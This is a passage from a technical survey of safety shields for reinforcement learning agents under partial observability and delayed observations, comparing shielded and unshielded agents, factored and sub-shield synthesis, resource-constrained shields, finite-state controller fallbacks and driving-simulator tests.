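An unshielded agent trained on Obstacle with everything the shield uses (the observation, the support and the list of actions the shield would allow) did worse than a shielded agent that received only the observation. An agent that receives the list only as an input still has to learn by crashing what the list means.

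Another unshielded agent on Obstacle, trained with DQN, failed even though it received the correct support. At one point it estimated a return of 784 for going south and 733 for going west, and went south, although this risked a collision in some of the states it could not rule out. When the support contained only those states, the same network estimated −456 for going south, but in the larger support the gain in the other states outweighed this. The agent went south again on the next move and hit a trap. Carr and colleagues conclude that DQN performs poorly under high uncertainty, but a learner may also take such a risk because it has the higher expected return.

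### Why a shield can speed up learning

A shield can speed up learning even though it removes actions. Carr and colleagues explain why with an example in which an agent has to choose between three regions. Region A is safe but has no route to the goal. In B, the agent always reaches the goal eventually. C has a route to the goal but also a small risk of disaster. An agent that chooses at random enters B only a third of the time. If C has the shorter route, the agent will often find the reward there first and come to prefer C. A reach-avoid shield blocks A and C from the start, whereas an avoid shield would leave A open.

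In Obstacle, an unshielded agent that moves at random crashes after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, a random agent can't crash and reaches the exit after about 47 steps. The learner therefore sees the positive reward in its first episodes, rather than a long series of crashes.

When rewards are sparse, designers often add small rewards for progress, such as moving closer to the goal. In these experiments, the extra rewards helped during the first 1,000 episodes but could lower the final performance, and they seemed to encourage unshielded agents to take risks. Shielded agents did better than unshielded ones with or without the extra rewards.

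### Removing the shield after training

A designer may want to remove the shield eventually, because it may be too strict for a task in which violations are unfortunate but not dangerous, and because a network is easier to analyse formally when it runs without one. Carr and colleagues trained REINFORCE with the shield for 1,000 episodes. They then tried both switching the shield off at once and applying it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0.

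| Setting | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |

All 1,867 violations after the sudden switch-off must have occurred in the last 4,000 episodes, so the agent failed in about 47% of them. Training had taught it where the reward was, and its returns stayed higher than those of an agent that never had a shield. But it had learned little about the actions the shield had always blocked.

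The fork shows how this happens. Under the shield, an agent never goes forward from {C-left, C-right}, so it gets no evidence that doing so is bad. It learns that going forward from {C-left} and {C-right} leads to the goal. Because a network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, it may also rate "forward" highly at {C-left, C-right}, before the first look, and the agent can choose that action once the shield is removed.

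During a gradual phase-out, the agent occasionally takes an action the shield would have blocked and learns from the penalty, while the shield still prevents most violations. The agent's returns were about as high as with a permanent shield. The 27 violations during training partly reflect the shield's protection, so the five violations after training are better evidence that the agent had learned to behave safely by itself.

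Five violations are few, but the abstract's claim that agents "remain safe" once the shield is off is too strong. The guarantee ends as soon as p falls below 1, because a single action that the shield would have blocked can lead to a support from which no policy is safe, and restoring the shield at the next step may be too late. The designer then has only a measured failure rate, which holds for the environment and rewards in which the agent trained.

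The estimator is harder to remove than the shield, because a network that has learned to use the support as an input can't run without it. Carr and colleagues leave this problem open.

### Where the shield did not help

On Evade, the shield hardly improved the returns. It often blocked nothing, and when it did block an action, the agent usually had an equally good alternative, such as going east instead of south or scanning the grid to locate its pursuer. Many of the blocked actions also carried only a tiny risk of collision, so taking them rarely lowered the return. A shield based on supports can't distinguish a tiny risk from a large one. Carr and colleagues acknowledge that blocking such actions could in principle make the agent perform worse.

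Evade also shows that a policy can be almost sure to reach its goal eventually and still rarely reach it within an episode. A random policy reached the door in about 1% of episodes without the shield and in 8% with it. The shielded policy is fair, so the theorem guarantees that it will almost surely arrive, but 350 steps were usually not enough.

On Refuel, the shield lowered returns when episodes were very short. The rover's movements are uncertain, and the shield makes it turn back and recharge just before it could get too far from a station. It may need several attempts before its movements turn out well enough to reach the goal. An unshielded agent risked running out of power and often reached the goal in under 13 steps. In longer episodes, the shielded agent had time for more attempts, and the disadvantage faded.

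The choice of learner also matters. On Intercept, DQN and DDQN had trouble finding the best policy even with the shield. Carr and colleagues suggest that these algorithms may not have had enough data to learn to interpret the supports they received as input.

### Later work

The theorems don't depend on the learning algorithm, so they also apply to newer algorithms. The results on learning speed are less certain to carry over, since they come from small networks with at most three hidden layers, mostly trained with REINFORCE.

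In their 2025 paper, Carr and colleagues divide a large model into parts, compute a smaller shield for each, and allow only the actions that all of these sub-shields allow. They again report 3,153 violations during training and 1,023 afterwards for agents without a shield. These are exactly the numbers from 2023, although the new paper uses four environments instead of six, so they are not an independent replication. The paper adds the share of successful runs:

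| Setting | Successful runs during training | Successful runs after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 25% | 40% |
| One shield | 90% | 95% |
| Sub-shields | 75% | 95% |

Agents with sub-shields had no violations either, but they took slightly longer to learn in small environments. In environments too large for a single shield, they clearly outperformed unshielded agents. When some training episodes started inside the separate parts of the model, the agents needed about 2,000 episodes to learn instead of 3,500.

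Other researchers have used the same constructions for different purposes. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) applies winning regions to planners, which search ahead through a model instead of learning by trial and error. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) compares the earlier shield with a new one on agents that perceive through a neural network, and reports that the earlier shield is sound but sometimes too conservative to be usable.

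## Factored, on-the-fly and finite-memory shields

The SAT-based method can fail even on small models. In a 2025 paper by Carr and colleagues, it did not finish computing a shield for a 401-state maze within 100,000 seconds, more than a day. A designer can instead compute winning regions for parts of the model, or consider only policies with little memory. Shields built in either way usually block more actions than the full shield would, and some also lose the guarantee that the agent never gets stuck.

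### Shields inside a planner

In *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, Sheng, Parker and Feng added shields to POMCP, a widely used planner that searches for its next action while the agent runs. POMCP does not compute the belief. It keeps a collection of sampled states, called particles, in which likely states appear more often. To choose an action, it picks a particle at random, simulates a run from that state, and repeats this thousands of times. It stores the results in a tree whose nodes are histories. After a history h that it has already explored, the simulation takes the action a with the highest value of

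V(ha) + c √(log N(h) / N(ha))

Here V(ha) estimates the return after taking a, N counts visits, and c is a constant. The second term favours actions that the planner has rarely tried. The simulation usually chooses actions at random beyond the explored part of the tree. The agent then takes the action with the highest V at the root, which represents its real history.

Sheng and colleagues compute a winning region in advance and check actions against it in one of two ways. With prior pruning, before the search starts, the planner removes any action at the root that could lead out of the region. Simulations can still pass through unsafe states later, so the value estimate V may include rewards that the agent could earn only by violating the specification. With on-the-fly backtracking, the planner checks every simulated step and removes an action as soon as the particles that follow it no longer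 form a winning support.

Either check works with one region for the whole model or with several smaller regions, which gives four variants. The table shows the average return over ten runs, with the search time per step in brackets.

| Model | States | No shield | Unsafe visits without shield | One region, pruning | One region, backtracking | Several regions, pruning | Several regions, backtracking |
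|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle(9) | 82 | 974 (0.13 s) | 1.9 | 944 (0.18 s) | 962 (0.32 s) | 939 (0.18 s) | 964 (0.28 s) |
| Refuel(9,6) | 470 | 742 (1.19 s) | 40.0 | −262 (1.36 s) | 905 (0.81 s) | −260 (1.41 s) | 761 (0.81 s) |
| Refuel(12,8) | 1,081 | −199 (1.54 s) | 192.1 | timeout | timeout | −248 (1.15 s) | 934 (0.62 s) |
| Rocksample(6,3) | 4,157 | 1,001 (0.16 s) | 0.7 | 493 (0.33 s) | 1,021 (0.36 s) | 841 (0.32 s) | 1,062 (0.32 s) |
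| Rocksample(9,6) | 1.2 million | 1,008 (0.87 s) | 1.9 | timeout | timeout | −119 (1.33 s) | 540 (1.40 s) |

No shielded agent entered an unsafe state. Pruning often greatly reduced the return, probably because the planner kept steering the agent toward routes that the shield blocked when the agent reached them. Backtracking avoids this, and on Refuel it earned a higher return than the unshielded planner. Sheng and colleagues call the extra search time negligible. It was always well under a second per step, but on Obstacle(9) backtracking more than doubled the search time.

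The safety guarantee is weaker than these zeros suggest, because the particles may miss a possible state. The planner started with 10,000 particles. A state with a probability of 1 in 100,000 is missing from a random sample of that size about 90% of the time. At the fork with the noisy look, ten readings of "left" would very probably leave no particle in C-right, and the shield would then allow "forward". Sheng and colleagues acknowledge the risk and recommend using a large enough set of particles. Tracking the exact support would remove the risk, but it requires a list of the possible transitions. POMCP needs only a simulator.

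### One region per room

The timeouts in the table mean that the solver could not finish computing the single region within an hour. The factored method divides the grid into rooms and computes a region for each. A room's model also includes outlets, which are the cells just outside the room that the robot can reach in one move. In this model, a robot that enters an outlet stays there forever.

The algorithm first computes the winning region of the room that contains the goal. It then marks the neighbouring rooms' outlets as targets if they lie in this region, computes the neighbours' regions, and continues outwards. It recomputes a room's region whenever that room gains new targets, and stops when no targets change.

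Sheng and colleagues show that the union of these regions is productive by following a path from room to room. From any support in a room's region, some path leads to the room's targets without leaving the region. If these targets are outlets, the algorithm marked them because they were winning in the next room, so the path can continue there. Repeating this step eventually leads to the real goal.

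The argument requires the outlets to be winning as a set. Suppose the corridor and the fork from the running example are separate rooms. F-left and F-right are each winning alone, but {F-left, F-right} is not. A program that tested the outlets one at a time would mark both as targets and allow "forward" before the first look, and the agent would get stuck at the fork. The proof also assumes that the whole support crosses into the next room together, which holds if the agent can always tell which room it is in.

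Even with these conditions, the union can be smaller than the full winning region. In an example from Sheng and colleagues, a robot's moves overshoot by one cell 20% of the time. The robot is in cell 4 of a row, just inside the right-hand room, and could continue safely from cell 5. Moving east could overshoot into an obstacle in cell 6, and another obstacle lies directly to the south. The robot can instead move west into the left-hand room and then east again. From cell 3, it overshoots into cell 5 with probability 0.2 and otherwise lands in cell 4, where it can try again, so it will almost surely reach cell 5.

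The factored algorithm cannot find this plan. Cell 4 is winning only if the left-hand room's cells are winning, and those cells are winning only if cell 4 is a target. Because of this circular dependency, the algorithm marks neither room as winning.

### Sub-shields that act together

With the sub-shields of Carr and colleagues, a support may span several parts of the model, each with its own estimator. If the agent might be in either of two quadrants of a maze, each sub-shield receives only the possible states in its quadrant, and the agent needs an action that both sub-shields allow.

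For avoid specifications, Carr and colleagues prove that an agent under the combined shield never enters AVOID. The proof requires that the parts together contain every state and that each part account for all the real starting states within it. As in the factored method, each part also includes the states just outside it, and any of these that belong to AVOID count as unsafe there. Every possible next state therefore lies in a part whose sub-shield checks it.

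The sub-shields may have no action in common, even when the theorem applies. Suppose we divide the fork example by the position of the hazard. One part contains C-left and F-left, the other contains C-right and F-right, and both contain *crash* and *goal*. Before the first look, one sub-shield receives {C-left} and the other {C-right}, so both allow "forward". The agent never crashes, as the theorem guarantees, but it gets stuck at the fork, just as it did with the perfect-perception shield.

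For reach-avoid specifications, a part that doesn't contain the goal needs its own target. Carr and colleagues use the states just outside the part that belong to a neighbouring part with a route to the goal. They find these routes from a graph of which parts border each other. But a border doesn't guarantee that the agent can win on the other side. For a safe hand-over, the next sub-shield must be able to win from every support the agent might arrive with. Carr and colleagues therefore add the states before the border to the next part's starting states, so that the solver accounts for these arrivals.

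Their theorem covers only the avoid case. This fits the lower success rate of agents with sub-shields during training, reported in the previous section.

The main benefit is the shorter computation. The table gives total synthesis times in seconds.

| Model | States | One shield | Sub-shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle(6) | 37 | 1 | 2 |
| Obstacle(10) | 101 | 598 | 55 |
| Obstacle(20) | 401 | timeout | 1,605 |
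| Refuel(10,12) | 1,201 | 816 | 150 |
| Refuel(16,18) | 4,609 | timeout | 860 |
| Evade(8,2) | 10,368 | 1,510 | 213 |
| Evade(10,2) | 16,391 | timeout | 1,609 |
| Intercept(10,1) | 9,690 | 1,861 | 450 |
| Intercept(16,1) | 49,235 | timeout | 4,601 |

Carr and colleagues claim to handle environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could, but the state counts support a smaller increase. On Intercept, the largest model solved with sub-shields has about five times as many states as the largest solved with one shield, and on Refuel about four times as many. They give no total state count for Evade(16,2), their largest Evade model, for which the sub-shields took 9,601 seconds.

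They chose all the divisions by hand, using quadrants for Obstacle and Refuel. Evade and Intercept have 16 parts, one for each combination of the agent's quadrant and the other robot's. They suggest that a program could look for weakly connected parts of the transition graph instead. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) derives a separate shield for each agent in a group that cannot communicate.

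### Batteries and fuel

Sometimes the model is large only because it includes a quantity that the agent can measure, such as its battery charge. Storing the charge in the state multiplies the number of states by roughly the battery's capacity. Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný (2023), in *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs*, keep such a quantity separate from the state. In their model, each action uses some of the resource, and special reload states restore it to full capacity. The agent must reach a goal almost surely without running out of the resource.

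If an action is safe for a given support at some charge level, it is also safe at any higher level. The shield can therefore store a single threshold τ(B, a) for each support B and action a, and allow a if and only if the current charge is at least τ(B, a).

Uncertainty can raise the battery charge an agent needs. Suppose a charger is two steps away and each step uses one unit of charge. An agent that knows the direction needs two units. If the charger could be on either side, the agent may walk two steps the wrong way and then four steps back to the charger, so it needs six units.

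If the designer computes these thresholds by treating supports as ordinary states and applying an existing algorithm for agents that see the state, the answer about reaching the goal can be wrong, as with the dummy door in the earlier section. Ajdarów and colleagues therefore use pairs of a support and a possible true state, but that alone isn't enough either. In their example, the agent moves at random to p or q, which look alike. Action a leads to r from p and to t from q, while action b does the opposite. Both r and t are chargers that look alike. The agent can reach the goal from r but can never leave t, although it can stay alive there by recharging.

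No policy can guarantee reaching the goal, since the agent has to choose between a and b without knowing whether it is in p or q. But the algorithm for fully observed models treats the whole pair as observed, including the true state. It therefore selects a in p and b in q, and incorrectly returns that the agent can always reach the goal.

The program fixes this by disabling some chargers. If the agent has no chance of reaching the goal safely from some pair, the program removes the ability to recharge from every pair with the same support. In the model, an agent can't wait forever without using the resource, except at the goal. An agent that could have survived in the trap will now eventually run out of the resource, so the safety calculation excludes the trap. The program repeats this until no such pairs remain. In the example, {r, t} loses its charger, and the program correctly finds that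 no policy wins from the start.

The resulting shield is exact, meaning that it blocks every action that could exhaust the resource or lead into a trap and allows every policy that safely reaches the goal almost surely. Computing it still takes time exponential in the number of states, but only polynomial in the number of digits of the capacity.

Ajdarów and colleagues combined the shield with POMCP and stored the exact support in each node of the search tree, so the shield does not depend on particles. They compared this planner with an unshielded one over 100 runs per task (1,000 for the tiger problem).

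| Task | States | Shield computation | Never ran out, shielded / unshielded | Reached the goal, shielded / unshielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger with unreliable hints | 8 | under 1 s | 100% / 87% | 57% / 49% |
| Underwater vehicle, 8 × 8 grid | 64 | 11 s | 100% / 61% | 98% / 60% |
| Underwater vehicle, 20 × 20 grid | 400 | 494 s | 100% / 6% | 87% / 5% |
| Electric car in Manhattan | 22,434 | 65 s | 100% / 99% | 50% / 56% |

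The unshielded planner ignores the charge when choosing actions, so it is a weak baseline. In Manhattan, it found a quick route with a small risk of running out of charge. The shield blocked that route, and fewer runs reached the goal in time.

### Adding memory to the model

All the shields described so far rely on sets of supports. A designer can avoid these sets when searching for a policy by limiting how much the policy remembers. A finite-state controller has a fixed set of memory nodes. At each step, it uses its current node and the latest observation to choose an action and its next node.

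A program can search for a controller with m nodes by copying the model m times and looking for a memoryless policy, as in the SAT-based method. Each state of the enlarged model is a pair ⟨s, n⟩ of an original state and a memory node. *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (2017) proves that such a policy exists if and only if a suitable controller with m nodes does. The copies can also store more specific information, such as a queue of pending actions when observations arrive late.

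Two nodes are enough for the fork with the exact look:

| Node | Latest observation | Action | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none yet | look | 1 |
| 1 | "left" | forward | 1 |
| 1 | "right" | forward | 2 |
| 1 | "fork" | turn right | 1 |
| 2 | "fork" | turn left | 2 |

The number of candidates grows quickly with the number of memory nodes. With four observations and two actions available after each, there are 16 deterministic policies without memory, 65,536 with two nodes and over two billion with three. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) notes that the search for a deterministic controller with a fixed number of nodes remains NP-complete. If the controller may randomise, its unknown action probabilities become parameters of a Markov chain, and the program searches for suitable values. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov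 Models* (2022) surveys methods for this search. In *Inductive synthesis of finite-state controllers for POMDPs*, Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2022) divide the work into two stages. The first chooses a set of candidate controllers, and the second searches that set.

If a search for a controller with m memory nodes fails, one with m + 1 nodes may still work. Too little memory can also cause an unavoidable loss in expected return, which *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* (Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff, 2026) calculates. In one of its examples, an agent moves around a ring of K positions and must name its position at every step. Sometimes a beacon reveals the position, and otherwise the agent only learns how far it has just moved. With M memory states, where M is a power of two that divides K, even the best controller is right in only a fraction M/K of the steps without a beacon. With 16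 positions and three bits of memory, this fraction is half, so if a wrong answer counted as a violation, no three-bit controller would be safe.

### A controller to fall back on

A single safe controller can serve as a fallback, a policy that takes over when the learner has no other safe option. It is not a shield by itself, because a learner needs several actions to choose from. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) uses a fallback outside the POMDP setting to supply an action whenever a monitor rejects the agent's choice. Users typically write this fallback themselves, though a solver can also generate one.

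Under partial observability, the fallback can also define the shield's safe region. Once a designer has fixed the controller, the model and the controller together form a Markov chain over pairs of states and nodes. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write its transition probabilities as

T(⟨s′, n′⟩ | ⟨s, n⟩) = η(n′ | n, z) × Σₐ δ(a | n, z) T(s′ | s, a)

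where z is the observation in state s, δ gives the controller's action probabilities, and η gives the probabilities of its next node. They use this chain to calculate a controller's expected return, but it can also show where the controller is safe.

For each node n, let Safe(n) contain the states from which the controller, started in n, satisfies the specification almost surely. A graph search over state-node pairs finds these sets in polynomial time, because the number of pairs is only the number of states times the number of nodes. The fallback region contains every support B that is a subset of Safe(n) for some n. The shield allows an action if every support that can result from it is also in this region.

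An agent under this shield always has an allowed action. If B is a subset of Safe(n), the controller's action at node n leads to a pair from which the controller still wins, whichever state in B is the true one. Each possible next support is therefore a subset of Safe(n′), where n′ is the controller's next node, so the shield allows the action. For a reach-avoid specification, the designer can also let the controller take over permanently after a fixed number of steps. The agent then reaches the goal almost surely, even if the learner is not fair.

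A drawback is that the shield blocks actions whose safe continuations differ from the controller's. How much this matters depends on the controller. At the fork, if the two-node controller acts the same way in the corridor in both nodes, Safe(1) contains both corridor states and F-left, and Safe(2) contains both corridor states and F-right. This gives the full winning region. A controller that only looks is also safe, but its region contains only the corridor supports, so the shield never lets the agent go forward. The SAT-based method avoids this limitation by combining many policies.

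Recent methods find controllers for models far too large to compute a full winning region for. Hudák and colleagues train a recurrent neural network with reinforcement learning, fit a small controller to its behaviour, and evaluate that controller exactly. On a version of Evade with 314,000 states, controllers with three nodes reached the goal with an average probability of 0.84, compared with 0.58 for the established solver SAYNT in the same 30 minutes. The figures were 0.99 and 0.80 on a version of Intercept with 130,000 states. SAYNT did better on a smaller rock-collecting model.

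These controllers maximise return or the probability of success, and Hudák and colleagues do not use them in shields. If a controller succeeds with probability 0.99, the starting support is still outside the fallback region for a reach-avoid specification. The controllers are also stochastic, and a network usually gives even bad actions a tiny probability, which could leave the safe sets nearly empty. A designer would have to remove a controller's unlikely actions and verify it again before relying on it as a fallback.

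## Shields for delayed observations

Even with an exact sensor, an agent can be uncertain about the current state if observations arrive late. It has only an old state and the actions it has sent since. Its belief support contains every state those actions could have led to from the old one.

Chen, Fränzle and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision and delays are the parents of failure*, study this problem as a game in which an agent and an adversarial environment each move once per step. They measure delay in single moves, but prove that an odd delay is as hard as the next even one, so delays of one and two moves both amount to one step. They also show that only the total delay matters, so a sensor that lags by one step combined with a motor that lags by two poses the same problem as a sensor that lags by three.

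### A pedestrian seen late

In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) built shields for delayed observations and tested them on simulated cars. In one model, each step lasts half a second, during which a pedestrian can move 1 m in any direction and the car can change its speed by 1 m/s. The car must not exceed 2 m/s within 5 m of a pedestrian ahead.

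Suppose the car is driving at 10 m/s and the pedestrian may walk straight towards it. Seven steps of braking bring the car down to 3 m/s, and the eighth brings it to the permitted 2 m/s. In the first seven steps the car covers 22.75 m and the pedestrian up to 7 m. The car must therefore start braking while the gap is still at least 22.75 + 7 + 5 = 34.75 m.

When observations are delayed, the gap between the car and the pedestrian has shrunk since the latest observation was made. The car can calculate its own movement exactly because it knows which actions it sent. At a steady 10 m/s, the car has moved 5 m for each step of delay, and the pedestrian may have come up to 1 m closer in the same time.

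| Delay | Pedestrian's possible position | Smallest reported gap at which braking can still start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | as reported | 34.75 m |
| 1 step (0.5 s) | within 1 m of the report | 40.75 m |
| 2 steps (1 s) | within 2 m | 46.75 m |
| 3 steps (1.5 s) | within 3 m | 52.75 m |

The uncertainty stops growing at 3 m because each new report gives another exact state. With a noisy sensor, the agent may never learn the exact state.

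The last reported state and the pending actions determine the support, so a model with |S| states, |A| actions and a delay of δ steps has at most |S| × |A|^δ supports, compared with up to 2^|S| − 1 in general. For a fixed delay, this number is polynomial in the size of the model, and the EXPTIME lower bound for hidden states does not apply. The number still grows exponentially with the delay.

### Raising the delay one step at a time

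The direct way to solve a delayed game is to add the queue of pending actions to the state and solve the enlarged game without delay. Each additional step of delay multiplies the number of states by the number of actions, as Tripakis pointed out in 2004. In one of Chen and colleagues' test games, with 360 states and nine actions, a delay of two steps increases the number of states to 29,242.

Their own method, which first appeared in the 2018 conference paper *What’s to Come is Still Unsure*, builds up the delay gradually:

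1. Solve the game without delay and record the safe actions in each state.
2. Add one step of delay. For each reported state and queue, find the states that the oldest pending action could lead to. Keep only the next actions that the previous solution allows in all of them, given the rest of the queue.
3. If no action remains, remove that combination of state and queue, along with every earlier action that could lead to it. Repeat until nothing changes.
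4. Return to step 2 until the delay reaches the required length.

Step 3 prevents stuck runs like the one at the fork, where intersecting the allowed actions was not enough.

A small game from Chen and colleagues shows the method at work. It has three ordinary states and a losing one. Without delay, the safe moves are:

| State | Safe action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | *a* | c2 |
| c1 | *b* | c3 |
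| c2 | *a* | c1 or c3 |
| c3 | *b* | c1 or c2 |

With a delay of one step, four combinations survive:

| Last reported state | Pending action | Possible current states | Safe next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | *a* | c2 | *a* |
| c1 | *b* | c3 | *b* |
| c2 | *a* | c1, c3 | *b* |
| c3 | *b* | c1, c2 | *a* |

After the agent receives a report of c1, the right action depends on what is pending, so the agent has to remember its queue. Without delay, it could choose its action from the current state alone.

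For a delay of two steps, there are twelve combinations of a state and two pending actions, but only four of them extend a row of the second table. One is c2 with *a* and then *b* pending. The action *a* leads to c1 or c3. With *b* still pending, the table allows only *b* next from c1 and only *a* next from c3, so no action is safe in both cases and the combination is removed. The same happens for c3 with *b* and *a* pending. The other two combinations start from c1, and each has one candidate action, which leads to a removed combination. No combinations remain, so no strategy can guarantee safety with this delay.

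The method can discard combinations early because an agent that can stay safe with a long delay can also do so with a shorter one, by waiting before it acts on each report. If the agent cannot stay safe from a combination with one step of delay, it therefore cannot do so with two. But when there is little to discard, the method grows as fast as the direct one, and Chen and colleagues give the same exponential worst case for both.

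The experiments use games in which a robot has to evade a child in a room with obstacles. The table gives running times in seconds, with a limit of one hour. In the last game, the child can move only left or down, and the direct method uses SafetySynth, a competition-winning solver based on decision diagrams.

| Game | Method | No delay | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 room | direct | 0.08 | 12 | 1,059 | not needed |
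| 4 × 4 room | incremental | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.25 | not needed |
| 7 × 7 room | direct | 7.8 | 2,183 | timeout | not needed |
| 7 × 7 room | incremental | 7.7 | 19 | 52 | not needed |
| 7 × 7 room, restricted child | direct, SafetySynth | 1.2 | 2.5 | 23 | 2,225 |
| 7 × 7 room, restricted child | incremental | 3.6 | 10 | 31 | 33 |

SafetySynth was faster than the incremental method for delays of up to two steps, but at three steps the incremental method was 67 times as fast. The last time given for each game is the time taken to prove that the robot can no longer guarantee its safety. In the 4 × 4 room, for example, the robot can stay safe by circling an obstacle when the delay is one step, but it cannot guarantee its safety when the delay is two.

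Even when delay leaves an agent with no strategy that guarantees safety, the environment may be unable to force a crash. Chen and colleagues describe a game in which the environment shows heads or tails and the agent must immediately repeat it. With any delay, the agent has to guess, so it cannot guarantee success. The environment cannot guarantee that the agent fails either, because the agent might always guess right. If the coin tosses are random, the agent will eventually fail with probability one.

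### Choosing a replacement action

Cano Córdoba and colleagues turn the solution of the delayed game into a shield. The shield looks up the safe actions for the last reported state and the queue, and replaces an unsafe choice with one of them. When several are available, it picks the one with the best average score over the possible resulting states. They propose two scores:

- *Controllability* is the longest delay under which the agent can still stay safe from a state, up to a chosen maximum.
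- *Robustness* is the length of the shortest path from a state to an unsafe one.

Controllability and robustness can favour different safe actions even in a simple grid. In an example from *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), the agent and the environment take turns moving a robot by up to one cell, and the robot must avoid two cells. For one delayed observation with "up" pending, only "up" and "left" are safe. Controllability slightly favours "left", with an average of 2.85 against 2.81, while robustness favours "up".

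Cano Córdoba proves that the robustness and controllability scores can differ by any amount. A robot at the entrance to a long, one-way corridor that leads to the heads-or-tails game is far from any unsafe state, so its robustness is high, but it cannot guarantee its safety if its observations are delayed at all. A robot beside a cliff in a deterministic world has low robustness because one wrong move is fatal. However, its controllability is unlimited because it can calculate its current position from any past observation and the actions it has taken since.

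To save memory, the shield may also store fewer pending actions than the delay requires. If it stores only the last μ of δ actions, every state it can control must be at least δ − μ + 1 steps from the nearest state in which the agent has already lost even without delay. Otherwise, the actions it did not store might have taken the agent there. With a delay of three steps and one stored action, this distance must be at least three steps.

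### Driving tests

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the shields in CARLA, a driving simulator, after modifying its standard driver to be more reckless. In one scenario, two cars approach an intersection and the shield controls only one of them. The other scenario is the pedestrian crossing. The models of both scenarios overestimate the cars' acceleration and underestimate their braking, to allow for the difference between the simulator and a finite-state model. The shields chose replacement actions by robustness.

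The shielded car avoided collisions in all the intersection tests, which varied the cars' positions and speeds. Longer delays made the shield brake earlier and switch on and off several times during a run. The shield brakes for the worst that the other car could have done since the last observation. The next observation often shows that this didn't happen, so the shield releases the brakes.

The table shows how many seconds each shield took to compute. The 1.5-second figure for the intersection without delay comes from Cano Córdoba's thesis.

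| Delay | Intersection | Pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 step (0.5 s) | 13 | 9 |
| 2 steps (1 s) | 48 | 34 |
| 3 steps (1.5 s) | 167 | 119 |

The car can accelerate, brake or coast, so each step of delay triples the number of possible queues. After the first step, the computing times grew by a factor of about 3.5 to 3.8 per step. If this continued, computing the pedestrian shield for a delay of five seconds would take roughly nine days. Shorter time steps would also increase the computing time, since a delay of 1.5 seconds would span 15 steps of a tenth of a second instead of three steps of half a second.

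In the pedestrian tests, the system also occasionally entered situations for which the shield had no safe action. This cannot happen inside the model if the agent starts in a safe situation and follows the shield. Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute it to discretisation errors. For example, the intersection model records distances in multiples of 2 m, but a car at 3 m/s covers 1.5 m per step, so its recorded position can differ from the real one. Such an error can put the car in a situation that the model treats as unreachable.

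No test run violated the safety rule even then, but the guarantee no longer applied. Cano Córdoba acknowledges that the shield's behaviour is undefined when reality departs from the model. He expects a finer grid to make these errors negligible, though it would also add states. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025) instead studies games in continuous time, with a known delay between scheduling an action and its taking effect. In its example, a controller must schedule a kick in advance so that it happens exactly when a box is in front of a piston.

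### The price of delay in a grid world

To measure how much a delay reduces the agent's performance, Cano Córdoba and colleagues had a robot collect treasures in a grid with four dead ends while a child chased it. The robot can move up to three cells per step and the child only one. They averaged the results over 100 games of 2,000 steps each. The thesis adds a shield that lets the robot choose from a list of safe actions.

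| Measure | Shield | No delay | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasures | replaces actions by robustness | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Treasures | replaces actions by controllability | 41.3 | 33.9 | 31.8 | 27.5 |
| Treasures | offers a list | 50.1 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 30.2 |
| Interventions | replaces actions by robustness | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |
| Interventions | replaces actions by controllability | 85.0 | 95.9 | 106.9 | 122.7 |
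| Interventions | offers a list | 117.4 | 150.4 | 160.1 | 182.2 |

With the robustness shield, the robot collected 37% fewer treasures under a three-step delay than with no delay, and the first step of delay accounted for more than half of that drop. When reports are delayed, the shield has to keep the robot further from the child's last reported position. The shield may not cause all of the drop, because the robot's own decisions also rely on delayed reports.

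The two scores gave similar results because they usually selected the same action. Robustness takes less computation because it only requires a search for the nearest unsafe state, whereas controllability requires solving the game for every delay up to the chosen maximum. The list shield let the robot collect more treasures but intervened more often, probably because a robot that picks its own safe action may stay close to the child and soon need another intervention, while replacement actions move it away from danger.

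### Varying delays and lost messages

In a real network, delays vary and messages can arrive out of order. Chen and colleagues prove that the safety problem is still no harder than under a constant delay of δ steps, provided that every message has a timestamp and arrives within δ steps. The receiver can store early messages until they are exactly δ steps old and then use the shield for the constant delay. The problem is also no easier, since every message might take the full δ steps.

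A controller can handle lost messages in a similar way if the number of consecutive losses is limited. Whenever a report arrives, the controller calculates actions for the next few steps to use if no further report comes. A plan made with fresh information might lead to a state that is safe only while reports keep arriving. The controller must therefore stay in states from which it can remain safe through the longest possible gap between reports.

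A shield built for a delay of δ steps works if the agent always has a report that is at most δ steps old. Delays and losses can add up. If reports take two steps to arrive and two in a row are lost, the newest available report can be four steps old. A designer who expects delays of up to d steps and up to k consecutive losses therefore needs a shield for a delay of d + k steps. Chen and colleagues claim that a maximum delay of δ steps and up to δ consecutive losses satisfy the condition, but the newest report could then be 2δ steps old.

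If the real delay exceeds the assumed bound, the guarantee fails. Suppose the pedestrian shield assumes a delay of one step, but the reports are three steps old and have no timestamps. The shield may wait to brake until the reported gap is 40.75 m, when the real gap may already be 22.75 m. Four steps later, the car could be less than 3 m from the pedestrian and still driving at 6 m/s. Timestamps would show that the report is too old, but the shield has no entry for such a long queue, so the designer has to provide an emergency response.

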